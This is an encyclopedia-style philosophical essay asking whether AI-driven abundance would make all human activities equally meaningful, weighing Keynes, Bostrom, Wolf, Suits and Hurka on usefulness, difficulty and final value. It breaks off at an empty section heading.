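# Would AI-driven abundance make all human activities equally meaningful?

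## Abundance, usefulness and meaning: the background

Meaning in life is what makes a life or an activity significant or worth caring about. Much of it seems to come from being useful, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led philosophers and economists to ask what would remain if machines did everything useful. Most people would probably say that a surgeon who spends Saturday removing tumours has a more meaningful day than an amateur chess player who spends it at a club tournament, because the surgeon's patients are better off. If machines operated better than any surgeon, at any hour and for less money, some patients might still choose the human, but they would gain nothing medically and might lose something. Would the surgeon's day still be more meaningful than the chess player's?

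According to the equal-meaning claim, no human activity would be more meaningful than any other under AI-driven abundance. The claim can be cheerful or bleak, because activities could be equal if all of them are worth doing or if none is. People who reject it look for something other than usefulness that would still make some activities more meaningful than others, such as the skill they take or the people they involve.

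### What the question assumes

Full automation is the assumption that machines can do every useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people. If a robot surgeon were better but ten times as expensive, hospitals would still hire human surgeons for many operations, and patients would still depend on them.

AI-driven abundance is a condition in which machines supply nearly all the goods and services people want at very low cost. Full automation makes abundance possible but does not guarantee it, because whoever owns the machines could keep most of the output. People who lose their jobs and cannot pay the rent have a more urgent problem than meaning, and the philosophical debate mostly assumes that problem has been solved. Even abundance cannot supply everyone with positional goods, whose value depends on others having less of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an example in *The path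 to utopia*, an interview with Greenberg (2024). If two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both.

In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI agents do much worse at long, open-ended work that has no automatic test of success.

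Researchers disagree about how soon that distance will close and how much would follow if it did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations, which change slowly, than on the technology. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and that both utopian and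 dystopian forecasts go wrong by treating it as something like a separate species. Elon Musk, by contrast, has predicted a future in which "no job is needed".

The argument from slow institutions is mostly about timing. If hospitals take thirty years to hand over their operating theatres to machines, that only delays the question about the surgeon. The writer Calum Chace, who reviewed Bostrom's book on the subject, raises a deeper doubt. He finds a fully "solved" world implausible because every problem people have solved so far has revealed several new ones. That may be right, and a world with an endless supply of new problems might always have some use for people. But machines might solve those problems better too, so doubting that the world will ever be fully solved is not quite the same as doubting full automation.

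### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes described the prospect of life without necessary work. He supposed that capital might grow by 2 per cent a year, multiplying about seven and a half times in a century, and that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He therefore predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years.

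Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever others have, and relative ones, which people satisfy only by getting ahead of others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but that growth could satisfy the absolute ones, perhaps quite soon. He expected that people would then prefer to spend their energy on other things, and that the struggle for subsistence would no longer be humanity's main problem.

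He viewed this with both hope and "dread". He wrote that evolution had fitted human beings for that struggle, and that its end would deprive them of their "traditional purpose". His evidence was impressionistic and included no figures. He pointed to well-off married women in England and the United States who no longer had to cook and clean but could find nothing they enjoyed more, and to people with independent incomes and no duties, most of whom, he thought, had failed to live well.

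In Keynes's essay, the fifteen-hour week is closer to a concession to human nature than to a forecast of how little work the economy would require, although people usually remember it as a forecast. Keynes expected that for a long time everybody would "need to do some work" to be contented, so he proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts so everyone would have some.

Keynes's forecast of wealth came true. Holt (2024), in *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"*, summarises the economist Jörg Bibow's finding that the output of industrialised countries has grown four to eight times since 1930. But the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted has not arrived. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, combined labour surveys from 160 countries and found that people with jobs work 43 hours a week on average. Americans aged 20 to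 59, including those without jobs, work about 30 hours a week, about the same as in 1900.

Keynes's forecast looks somewhat better on other measures. In WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025), Andreescu, Loubes, Piketty and Robilliard estimate that working time worldwide fell from about 3,200 hours a year in 1800 to about 2,100 in 2025, and that people took 35 to 40 per cent of the rise in productivity as leisure. Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* gives a Swiss working week of 47 hours in 1930 and about 35 now, after allowing for holidays. Averaged over adult life, Swiss men's working time has roughly halved, since they also start work later and spend longer in retirement. The estimates differ partly because they cover different people. The Swiss lifetime figure covers only men, whereas Gethin and Saez find that men's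 hours fell as countries grew richer while women moved into paid jobs, and that in many regions the two changes cancelled out.

There is no agreed explanation for why people took most of the gain as goods. Bibow lists six possible explanations, including that people care most about their position relative to others and that work may be more enjoyable than it was. Gethin and Saez emphasize public policy. Once they account for schooling and pensions, a country's income no longer predicts how much its young and old people work.

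Keynes was wrong about what people would choose, but this record should not reassure us about full automation. For ninety years, people who wanted more could usually get it by working, because employers wanted their labour. Bostrom replied to Greenberg that wanting more does not create jobs if machines do everything better and more cheaply. People would still want more, but with a few exceptions employers would no longer want human labour, so most people could not choose to work for more.

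### Shallow and deep redundancy

Keynes was thinking of paid work and housework. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would happen if the loss went much further, to a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose. He distinguishes two degrees of redundancy on the way to that condition.

Shallow redundancy is a world where nobody needs human paid work but many other efforts still have a point. Nearly everyone loses their job, though in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom names priests and politicians among the possible exceptions, because people might want humans in those roles even if machines could do the same things. But someone who wants to be fit still has to exercise, and someone who wants to know Greek still has to study it, because no other person or machine can do it for them. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep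 Utopia*, explains that Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as a relatively superficial problem. Bostrom's answer is a culture of leisure that would teach people to live well without employment, through things like the arts, sport, nature and conversation.

Deep redundancy is a world where machines could provide even the benefits of leisure, learning and care better without human effort. Hammerton's examples are exercise and study. Tiny robots might condition a person's body during sleep, and AI might edit new knowledge directly into the brain. The Greek student would then be learning slowly what they could acquire overnight. Looking after children could become redundant too. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents might one day slightly harm their children by raising them personally, since a machine would do it better.

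Brain editing is much harder than robot surgery. Bostrom explained to Bi that a machine would have to read the state of up to trillions of synapses (the connections between brain cells), work out what they encode, calculate which changes would add the new knowledge without damaging the old or altering the personality, and then make those changes. He called this a task for mature superintelligence. Until then, reading and thinking remain the best way to learn. Surgeons could therefore lose their jobs long before students lose their reason to study, and an argument about meaning that holds in a deeply redundant world may fail in a shallowly redundant one.

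The two cases share a mechanism. An effort loses its point when its only purpose is a result that a shortcut can also produce. Someone who runs only to keep their heart healthy has no reason to run once a machine can do that for them. Someone who wants to have run a marathon still has a reason to run, because no shortcut counts as running one.

### Instrumental and final value

Philosophers describe the difference between these runners using the terms instrumental value and final value. Something has instrumental value because of what it brings about, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Surgery has instrumental value, since people want it only for its results. An evening with an old friend has final value if anything does. Many activities have both kinds of value. For example, a chess player may play to keep a sharp mind and also because the game is beautiful.

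Full automation threatens the instrumental value of human effort by shrinking the difference that effort makes. A patient's recovery is worth as much as ever, but the surgeon makes less difference to it because the patient would have recovered anyway. If the surgeon's day was more meaningful than a chess player's only because of that difference, it is no longer more meaningful. If operating well also has final value, some of its value remains, and surgery and chess can be compared as activities worth doing for their own sake.

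Keynes hoped that people in a rich world would again "value ends above means and prefer the good to the useful". He made fun of the "purposive" man who loves only his cat's kittens, then only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. Such a man values things only as means to other things and never reaches anything he values for itself. Bostrom is less sure that practical necessity can disappear without damage. In the conversation with Greenberg, he compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He does have proposals for what might replace these necessities.

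### Meaning, happiness and moral worth

Meaning is also distinct from happiness and from moral goodness. The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues this with everyday examples in her Princeton lectures, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*. She stays up all night to sew wings on the butterfly costume her daughter will wear in a parade. She does this out of love for her daughter, not out of duty or for her own benefit, as she would much rather sleep. People act in the same way for things they love, as when a cellist goes on practising past the point where it does the cellist any good. Wolf calls such reasons "reasons of love" and thinks that being open to them is at the core of a meaningful life.

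Given this distinction, it would still be an open question whether some activities were more meaningful than others even if machines made everybody richer, healthier and more cheerful than anyone alive today. Bostrom also distinguishes how meaningful a life is from how good it is overall. According to Hammerton, he argues that even if lives in his utopia had less meaning, intense pleasure and the experience of beauty might make up for it.

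### Three accounts of meaning

Philosophers disagree about what meaning consists in, if it is neither happiness nor virtue. Some think it requires God or a soul, while nihilists think that nobody's life has any. Most of the argument about automation takes place among philosophers who think that people can find meaning in a purely physical world. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) lists three main views of this kind: subjectivism, objectivism and a hybrid of the two. The definitions in the survey chapter *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in life* apply to parts of a life, such as a job or a hobby, as well as to whole lives.

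Subjectivism holds that if a person cares about something in a suitable way, that is enough for it to add meaning to their life. On this view, Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever, would have a meaningful life if he loved rolling it. Critics find this hard to accept. Chace retells a case that Bostrom takes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character called Peer rewires his own mind so that he delights in carving perfect chair legs, even after carving hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, but Bostrom judges his life to be boring all the same. A committed subjectivist can answer that Peer has no reason to share this outsider's complaint.

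According to objectivism, a component of a life can add meaning even if the person does not care about it, because what counts is its worth. A surgeon who disliked the work but saved hundreds of lives would have done something meaningful. Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of the subject, holds a broadly objectivist theory. Hammerton reports that, on Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value, which people could no longer do if all their effort were redundant.

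Wolf defends the hybrid view, on which meaning requires both caring and worth. She writes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Her view combines two pieces of popular advice, to find your passion and to be part of something larger than yourself, because she thinks each leaves out something crucial. On her view, a person does not live meaningfully if nothing grips them or if only worthless things do. Her examples of the latter are someone who loves smoking marijuana all day and someone who loves doing endless crossword puzzles. The book version, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf, 2010), adds that the person must be "able to do something about it or with it", so admiring a valuable thing from a distance is not enough.

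The formula does not settle the cases of the surgeon and the chess player. The chess player is hard to distinguish from the crossword enthusiast without an account of why chess is worthier than crosswords. The surgeon has trouble meeting the condition about doing something. Wolf mentions creating, protecting, promoting and honouring as ways of engaging with a valuable object. When machines protect patients better than people can, a surgeon can still honour the art of surgery, but that is a weaker form of engagement than saving someone. The demand for objective worth is also disputed. Wolf notes that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt forcefully rejects it, though he agrees with her that reasons of love are essential to meaning.

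Which of the three accounts we accept affects how much meaning automation could take away. On subjectivism, the surgeon's work loses meaning only if the surgeon stops caring about it. On an objectivism like Metz's, it loses meaning when it stops being useful. On Wolf's view, it depends on whether an operation that no patient needs a human to perform is still worth loving.

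## The case that all activities would become equally meaningful

The equal-meaning claim extends the comparison of the surgeon and the chess player to everything people do. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. Some activities are more meaningful than others today because they contribute more. Surgery saves lives and chess does not.
2. Under full automation, no human activity contributes anything that machines could not.
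3. Nothing except contribution makes one activity more meaningful than another.
4. So under AI-driven abundance, no human activity is more meaningful than any other.

The argument is valid: anybody who accepts premises 2 and 3 has to accept the conclusion. (Premise 1 only explains why equality would be a change from how things are now.)

Premise 2 nearly follows from the definition of full automation, but it depends on what counts as contributing. Suppose two lifeguards see a child go under and one reaches her first. The child would have lived either way, but the first lifeguard still saved her. By that standard, a surgeon who operates exactly as well as the machine still saves the patient. So a defender of premise 2 has to hold that contributing means making a difference to the outcome. That is easier to believe when the machine is the better surgeon, because a human who insists on operating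 then adds risk. Some contributions, such as an apology, have to come from a particular person. Premise 2 still looks true of most work, but premise 3 is much more doubtful.

### Equal in what sense

People often confuse three conclusions here. The optimistic one is that all activities would be equally meaningful, so surgery and counting blades of grass would both be meaningful, and to the same degree. The pessimistic one is that all activities would be equally meaningless. The sceptical one is that it would make no sense to ask whether one activity, such as surgery, is more meaningful than another, such as chess.

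As it stands, the argument shows only that all activities would be equally meaningful, not how meaningful they would be. The bleak conclusion that none would have any meaning requires a stronger version of premise 3, in which contribution is the only source of meaning and not just the only source of differences in meaning. The philosopher Harvey Lederman expresses a similar mood in Life & Letters (2026), where he describes his "dread" of a world in which machines do all mathematics and all other work, though his worry is more about people no longer being needed.

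The conclusion that all activities would become equally meaningful requires an extra premise, that something other than contribution gives every activity the same amount of meaning. It is hard to think what that could be, since enjoyment, skill and love all vary from one activity to the next. Free choice is perhaps the best candidate, because people in an abundant world would do almost everything by choice. But then a freely chosen day of watching advertisements would be as meaningful as a freely chosen day with one's children, and few people would accept that without further argument.

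The sceptical conclusion does not imply that all activities are equally meaningful. Suppose that learning Greek and learning the cello were exactly equal in meaning. Then a slightly better Greek course, say one with a teacher who tells better stories, should be more meaningful than learning the cello. Most people do not think the better teacher settles the matter. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang used cases like this to argue that neither of two options may be better even though they are not equal. If activities under abundance were related in that way, nobody could rank them. The equal-meaning claim would then be true only in the sense that no activity would be more meaningful than any other, and calling them equal would be misleading.

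The three conclusions also have different practical consequences. Someone who accepts the cheerful one can take up any activity with a good conscience, while someone who accepts the bleak one has no reason to take up any. The sceptic can still follow personal preferences but has to give up the idea that they reflect real differences in meaning.

### Who holds the view

Hardly anyone explicitly argues that abundance would make all activities equally meaningful. The claim mostly appears as an implication of other views or as something critics attack. Writers who look forward to abundance still tend to consider some activities more meaningful than others.

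In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (a eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster), Chapman (2026), who writes about meaning and nihilism, considers the worry that people would lose all meaning if AI did everything better. Chapman answers that what people find meaningful would change but most meaning would survive. Meanings already fade all the time. For example, the public controversies people were worked up about a few years ago are mostly forgotten, and others have taken their place. Chapman also thinks that work is meaningful "only for a minority", and that many people enjoy the company at work more than the work itself. Perhaps, then, they could keep the company without the tedium, in something like an improved version of village life.

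This is a forecast that some activities would lose meaning while others gained it, not that all would become equally meaningful. Chapman's remarks on nihilism are more relevant to the sceptical conclusion. Chapman describes people who feel that nothing is meaningful enough because they want meaning to be ultimate or cosmic, and replies that such meaning was never available and that ordinary meanings are the only ones there are. Someone who agrees can concede that no cosmic ranking of activities would exist under abundance, because none exists now.

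Metatrends, a newsletter for enthusiasts of technological abundance, goes further than Chapman in separating meaning from usefulness. Its essay on purpose after AI welcomes the end of "the confusion between purpose and productivity" and argues that meaning comes from things people do for their own sake. But the essay also contrasts Greek leisure, devoted to philosophy and athletics, with Roman "bread and circuses", and warns against the Roman path. If all activities were equally meaningful, the Roman path would involve no loss of meaning.

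According to Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, a common response to worries about automation is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, "often in better activities". Scripter doubts that this makes up for the loss. Either way, the response relies on some activities being better than others for reasons unrelated to employment.

So the case for the equal-meaning claim has to be put together from parts. Four lines of thought give it most of its support.

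### When everything becomes a game

The first argument comes from *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue by the philosopher Bernard Suits. In Aesop's fable, the ants work all summer while the grasshopper plays, and the grasshopper starves. Suits sides with the Grasshopper, who argues in the dialogue that playing games is the ideal of existence. The argument depends on an exact account of what a game is.

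In the short version, which Vossen (2020) quotes, a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The longer version has four parts, and golf illustrates them well:

- There is a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is that a ball ends up in a hole.
- The player may use only certain means, in this case hitting the ball with a club.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
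- The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. Someone who kept to the clubs only because a guard would shoot anyone who touched the ball would not, on this account, be playing.

The last part means that, for Suits, nothing a person must do can be a game. Yorke (2019) stresses this point in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* and quotes Suits's distinction between working, which is "doing things you have to do", and playing, which is doing things for fun.

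Next, the Grasshopper imagines a world in which nobody has to do anything. Machines respond to thoughts, so anybody can get a house by wishing for it. Somebody who loves carpentry might still build one by hand. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* explains that this carpenter already has a house, and building another is about as productive as putting a basketball through a hoop. The carpenter has turned down a more efficient means for the sake of the activity, so house-building has become a game. The same goes for a scientist who works out an answer that anybody could look up. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls such activities "games by default". Chess and golf are "games by design", because people invented them as games.

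Suits's utopia comes very close to supporting the claim that all activities would be equally meaningful. The surgeon and the chess player seemed to be doing different kinds of thing, but in that utopia both are playing games. Danaher adds that nothing of value depends on success in any of these games.

But two activities can both be games without being equally good games. The Grasshopper himself worries that people in utopia will be bored, and he urges us to start devising "wonderful games" now, which would be pointless if all games were equally good. Yorke argues that the threat of boredom rules out many existing games. Anyone can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, players' decisions have no effect in Snakes and Ladders, and people with endless time might exhaust even chess. Danaher thinks Yorke's standard is too high, since a game can be absorbing until somebody solves it, and humans may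 not be able to understand a machine's solution. Both still rank games, though, and neither ranks them by usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Boredom also poses a problem for premise 2. Yorke points out that people in Suits's utopia still need to eat and avoid boredom. Danaher calls the utopia "hypo-instrumentalist" because many practical needs have gone but some remain. If only their own activity can meet the need to avoid boredom, then games that are better at preventing it are more useful.

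It is also unclear whether everything in utopia would be a game. Suits's definition fits activities that people make harder than they have to be. Lying in the sun involves no obstacle, and the same seems true of talking with a friend or listening to music. Even if the definition put surgery and chess on the same level, it would not settle how either compares with these activities.

Yorke concludes that the utopian argument fails on its own terms. He says that people who live with scarcity cannot picture life without it, and so have no good reason to believe that playing games would be ideal. Danaher is less pessimistic, partly because some very rich people already live almost without scarcity, and one could look at how they spend their time. If Yorke is right, his objection also undermines the equal-meaning claim, because we would not know enough about the games of utopia to call them equally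 meaningful.

Suits worried about how people would react to learning that everything they do is play. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the carpenters and scientists of utopia discover that they are only playing and conclude that their lives are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are worth more than the machines' houses and that solved problems need solving again. Eventually they outlaw the machines and forget that they were ever playing. Vossen describes their choice as one between "delusion and oblivion". They think a life of play is hardly worth living because they had assumed that only useful work can give a life its point. This is the strengthened version of premise 3, which the Grasshopper does not accept.

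### Sisyphus and push-pin

Subjectivism supports the equal-meaning claim more directly, because it denies that activities have any worth of their own to compare. The Sisyphus who loves rolling his stone comes from the last chapter of the philosopher Richard Taylor's *Good and Evil* (1970). Taylor argued that Sisyphus's labour is meaningless because it never comes to anything, not because it is painful or hard. He then imagined that the gods, out of mercy, put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that gives him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. The stone still rolls back every time, but Sisyphus can now do what he most wants for ever, and Taylor thought this was all the meaning anyone could ask for.

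Taylor also imagined changing the result of Sisyphus's labor, so that the stones stay at the top and he builds a beautiful temple from them. Taylor thought that once the temple was finished, Sisyphus would have nothing left to do except look at it and would be bored for eternity. In an abundant world, machines would produce all such results. If Taylor was right, this would take away nothing that matters, as long as people still wanted to do the activities themselves.

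In *The Rationale of Reward* (1825), Jeremy Bentham wrote that, prejudice apart, push-pin is "of equal value with the arts and sciences of music and poetry". Push-pin was a children's game in which players tried to push one pin across another. Bentham still ranked activities by the pleasure they give. His next sentence adds that if push-pin gives more pleasure, it is more valuable than either, and he went on to point out that everybody can play it, whereas only a few people enjoy poetry. John Stuart Mill later objected that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who know both higher and lower pleasures prefer the higher ones. Bentham was writing about pleasure, so his remark applies to meaning only if meaning works in the same way.

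Taylor's view is about meaning, but it does not quite imply that all activities are equally meaningful. If caring about an activity is what makes it meaningful, no activity is more meaningful than another independently of who does it. But each person cares about some activities more than others, so those activities are still more meaningful for that person. The view also does not depend on machines. If Taylor was right, someone who loved counting grass could always have had as meaningful a life as a surgeon, and premise 1 was never true. Taylor later abandoned the view, and in *Time and Life's Meaning* (1987) he tied meaning to creative activity, which would again make some activities more meaningful than others.

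### Hunters, farmers and fake jobs

The historical argument holds that people in every age have believed that life would be empty without the work their age required, and have always been wrong. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, makes a version of it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggesting that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and would have imagined a well-fed technological society as "devoid of purpose". OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, makes another in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he says that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today "have fake jobs" and are playing games to entertain themselves. Altman hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important and satisfying.

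If that is right, people who are convinced that surgery is more meaningful than chess may be making the hunter's mistake of confusing what happens to be scarce with what matters.

These are thought experiments, though, and the hunters and farmers in them hold whatever views the argument requires. Amodei offers his only as an illustration of how hard such things are to predict. Both men also sell the technology and have an interest in a reassuring answer. The historical record does not fit the argument very well either. Metatrends describes how Greek aristocrats left work to slaves and resident foreigners and ranked philosophy, politics and athletics highest. Yet a Greek city could have survived much longer without philosophers than without people to grow its food. If anything, the aristocrats ranked activities in reverse order of need, according to the social standing of whoever did them.

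A defender could answer that the changing rankings in these stories strengthen the case, since they make any ranking look more arbitrary. Perhaps they do, but people have also disagreed wildly about medicine, and that does not make all treatments equally effective. Each society also replaced its old ranking with a new one rather than giving up ranking altogether.

In a 2025 interview, as reported in Futurism's *Altman Reality*, Altman called farming "real work" because farmers keep people alive. He ranked activities by need, suggesting that modern jobs may be less real than farming but more real than the entertainments of the future. Yet he also told the interviewer, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman*, that people "will still have tons of meaning", so he apparently thinks an activity can meet little need and still mean a lot. If so, he rejects premise 1, and activities can stay meaningful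 after automation without becoming equally meaningful.

Amodei argues that it is "very likely a mistake" to call a task meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He enjoys trying to get faster at biking up a mountain and hardly cares that other people are much faster. This is a good reply to the bleak conclusion that AI would make human activities meaningless. Amodei adds that meaning comes mostly from human relationships, which would make an afternoon with friends more meaningful than an afternoon of biking. But his examples come from the spare time of someone with a very consequential job, and a bike ride may feel different to someone who does nothing else all week.

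### The harm in ranking by output

The last argument is ethical. If the meaning of people's days depends on what they produce, then those who produce little, such as people with severe disabilities, the very old and people who cannot find work, have less meaningful days. That conclusion is insulting, and people who come to believe it about themselves can suffer badly. Full automation would put nearly everybody in that position. A measure on which almost everyone scores zero would do a great deal of harm and guide nobody's choices, so it seems better to abandon it and treat whatever people do with their time as equally worthwhile.

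The first half of this argument is persuasive, and it would be a good reason to stop ranking activities by output even if machines never replaced anyone. The second half does not follow. People could still rank activities by something other than output, and they could do so without ranking people. A man who gives up television for the cello may have a more meaningful evening, but he does not acquire more rights or deserve more concern. Even if every ranking hurt somebody, that would be a reason to keep quiet about the rankings, not to think them false. Denying differences can hurt people too. A woman who has spent thirty years compiling a dictionary of her grandparents' dying language would not feel respected if somebody told her that counting grass would have been equally meaningful.

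### Hobbies as a test

None of the four supports defends premise 3, which can be tested against how people view hobbies. Hobbies already have almost no practical use. If only contribution made some activities more meaningful than others, people should regard all hobbies as about equally meaningful, and few people do. Most would say that a retired bus driver who learns to play Bach is doing something more meaningful than one who spends the same hours refreshing a news feed. This evidence is common observation, not a survey, and people disagree about particular cases, but the test only requires that they see some differences.

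The defender's best reply is that the ranking of hobbies also comes from usefulness. Music teaches discipline, chess supposedly sharpens the mind, and people who grew up in a world that rewards these qualities admire them in leisure too. If so, the ranking would slowly fade once discipline and sharp minds were no longer useful.

The reply implies that people should admire hobbies roughly in proportion to their hidden usefulness, which seems wrong. Jogging is good for the heart, while climbing a cliff without a rope has no practical use and may well be fatal, but hardly anyone admires the jogger more. Whether people admire the climb because it is difficult, and whether difficulty adds meaning, are separate questions. The reply does have some force for hobbies like chess, where the two explanations predict much the same ranking. Also, nobody has yet observed how people rank hobbies in a world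 without useful work.

Another way to reject premise 3 is to argue that some things have final value, meaning that they are good in themselves. An essay in Wisdom of Crowds finds this view in the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's answer to a question from the columnist Ross Douthat about human purpose after AI. On this interpretation, such goods give life a purpose, so people would have to think harder about virtue and wisdom once machines had met every practical need. If wisdom is good in itself, then an activity that makes a person wiser has value that counting grass lacks. A defender of premise 3 would have to show that there are no such goods, or that all activities share in them equally.

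### A scored example

Some invented scores help show what removing usefulness does and does not change. Suppose four things, each scored from 0 to 10, add to an activity's meaning: its usefulness, its difficulty, the understanding it brings, and the ties to other people it involves.

| Activity | Usefulness | Difficulty | Understanding | Ties to others | Total | Total without usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
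| Performing surgery | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 26 | 17 |
| Proving a theorem | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 24 | 20 |
| Playing chess | 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Tic-tac-toe with a child | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Counting grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing usefulness brings the activities' totals closer together. Surgery leads chess by 11 points when usefulness counts and by only 2 when it doesn't, which supports the view that automation would nearly erase the difference between a surgeon's day and a chess player's. The theorem also overtakes surgery. But the totals are still far from equal, and counting grass remains well behind everything else.

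The result depends on how the scores are combined as well as on the scores themselves. Adding them up assumes that a point for difficulty counts as much as a point for ties to others. If each point for ties counted more than three times as much as a point for anything else, tic-tac-toe with a child would rank first among the five once usefulness was removed. Adding also assumes that the other scores stay the same when usefulness disappears, which is doubtful. Some of the surgeon's ties to others surely exist because patients depend on the surgeon. If the score for those ties fell from 4 to 1, surgery would total 14 and drop below chess.

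Adding the scores also assumes that a high score on one thing can make up for a zero on another. If we multiplied them instead, an activity would need a little of everything. But then chess would score zero today because it has no usefulness, and it would tie with counting grass, which seems clearly wrong. Multiplying only the three scores other than usefulness gives the theorem 162, surgery 160, chess 96, and the other two activities zero, so the theorem and surgery almost tie.

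However, the five activities are equally meaningful only if difficulty, understanding and ties to others all have zero weight. Counting grass and tic-tac-toe are equally difficult and differ only in ties to others, so they are equally meaningful only if ties have zero weight. Chess is then as meaningful as counting grass only if difficulty and understanding also have zero weight, assuming none of the three factors makes an activity less meaningful. Premise 3 amounts to giving all three zero weight, so the arithmetic can't support the claim that all activities are equally meaningful, which needs an independent reason for the zero weights.

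A subjectivist would raise a more basic objection to the table and ask whose scores it contains. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls found the case surprising and wondered whether the man was neurotic, but accepted that if this really was his nature, counting grass was the good for him. On the subjectivist's view, the table should have a single column for how much the person cares about each activity, and this man's table would rank counting grass well above mathematics. A chess player's table would look different, and there would be no common table for judging which of them was right.

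This is a serious objection to the view that the scores describe the activities themselves. It does not support the equal-meaning claim, though, because each person's table still ranks some activities above others. The activities would be equally meaningful only to someone who cared about all of them equally, and for that person they already are.

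## The case that difficulty and skill would still rank activities

The argument for equal meaning works only if difficulty doesn't matter once activities stop being useful. But several philosophers think that doing something difficult well is valuable for its own sake, so a good game of chess is worth more than a game of tic-tac-toe even when neither is useful to anyone. If they are right, premise 3 is false, and people could still rank much of what they do after machines took over the useful work.

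These philosophers mostly write about what is good in a life, and a further argument is needed to show that the same things make it meaningful. That argument is easy to make on Wolf's hybrid view, because a difficult skill could be worth loving. Wolf herself might disagree, since she sees little worth in crossword puzzles, which can be difficult. A strict subjectivist would say that difficulty adds meaning only for people who care about it.

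### Why chess beats tic-tac-toe

Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good* (2006), disagree about what makes games worth playing. Thomas Hurka, who wrote the first half, starts from Suits's definition of a game and points out that unnecessary obstacles do not always make a game difficult. In rock, paper, scissors, players may not wait to see each other's hands, which makes winning harder. The game is still easy, though, and Hurka thinks playing it has little value. In his view, a good game is difficult by absolute standards, but not so difficult that nobody can succeed.

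Hurka gives two reasons for thinking that difficulty is good in itself. One is that it explains what people count as an achievement. Tying a shoelace is not an achievement unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. The shoelace is the stronger example because only the difficulty changes and the result stays the same, whereas a successful business also produces more than a sale does.

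Hurka's other reason comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like. Somebody on the machine may believe they have climbed Everest when they have not. Hurka thinks this bothers people because they value a rational connection to reality. People have this connection through knowledge when their beliefs fit the facts, and through achievement when they make the facts fit their goals.

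Aristotle would have said that the best achievements have the best goals. Hurka looks instead at how the steps fit together, and he illustrates this with a simple calculation. Each goal a person reaches is worth 1 unit, plus 1 more for every other goal they reached as a means to it. Suppose someone reaches a main goal by way of two intermediate goals, and each of those by way of two smaller ones. The four smallest goals are worth 1 unit each, the two intermediate ones 3 each and the main goal 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would be worth only 7. If bad luck stops the person at the last step, the total falls to 10, so winning matters on this model.

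A plan in chess can have several layers. A player may give up a pawn to open a line, open the line to bring out a rook, and bring out the rook to attack the king. Tic-tac-toe has hardly any room for such plans. Hurka adds that an achievement can be more valuable if it requires variety, precision, or keeping a great deal in mind at once. He admits that the model does not cover brute strength. People admire weightlifters more than the winners of pie-eating contests, and he leaves open whether this is just a historical accident.

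The player's attitude matters too. Someone who golfs only for money accepts the rules because the money depends on them, while an amateur accepts them partly because they make the game hard. Hurka holds that loving a good thing for the property that makes it good is a further good, so an amateur gets value from both the difficulty and loving it. In an abundant world nobody would need to play for money, so playing for love of the difficulty might become more common.

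In the other half of *Games and the Good*, John Tasioulas argues that the primary good in games is play, not achievement. If so, difficulty would matter less than whether people are really playing, and a parent and child absorbed in tic-tac-toe might get more of that good than two bored chess masters. That would change the ranking of many activities, but absorbed play would still differ in value from bored play.

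### What a trivial goal can and cannot give

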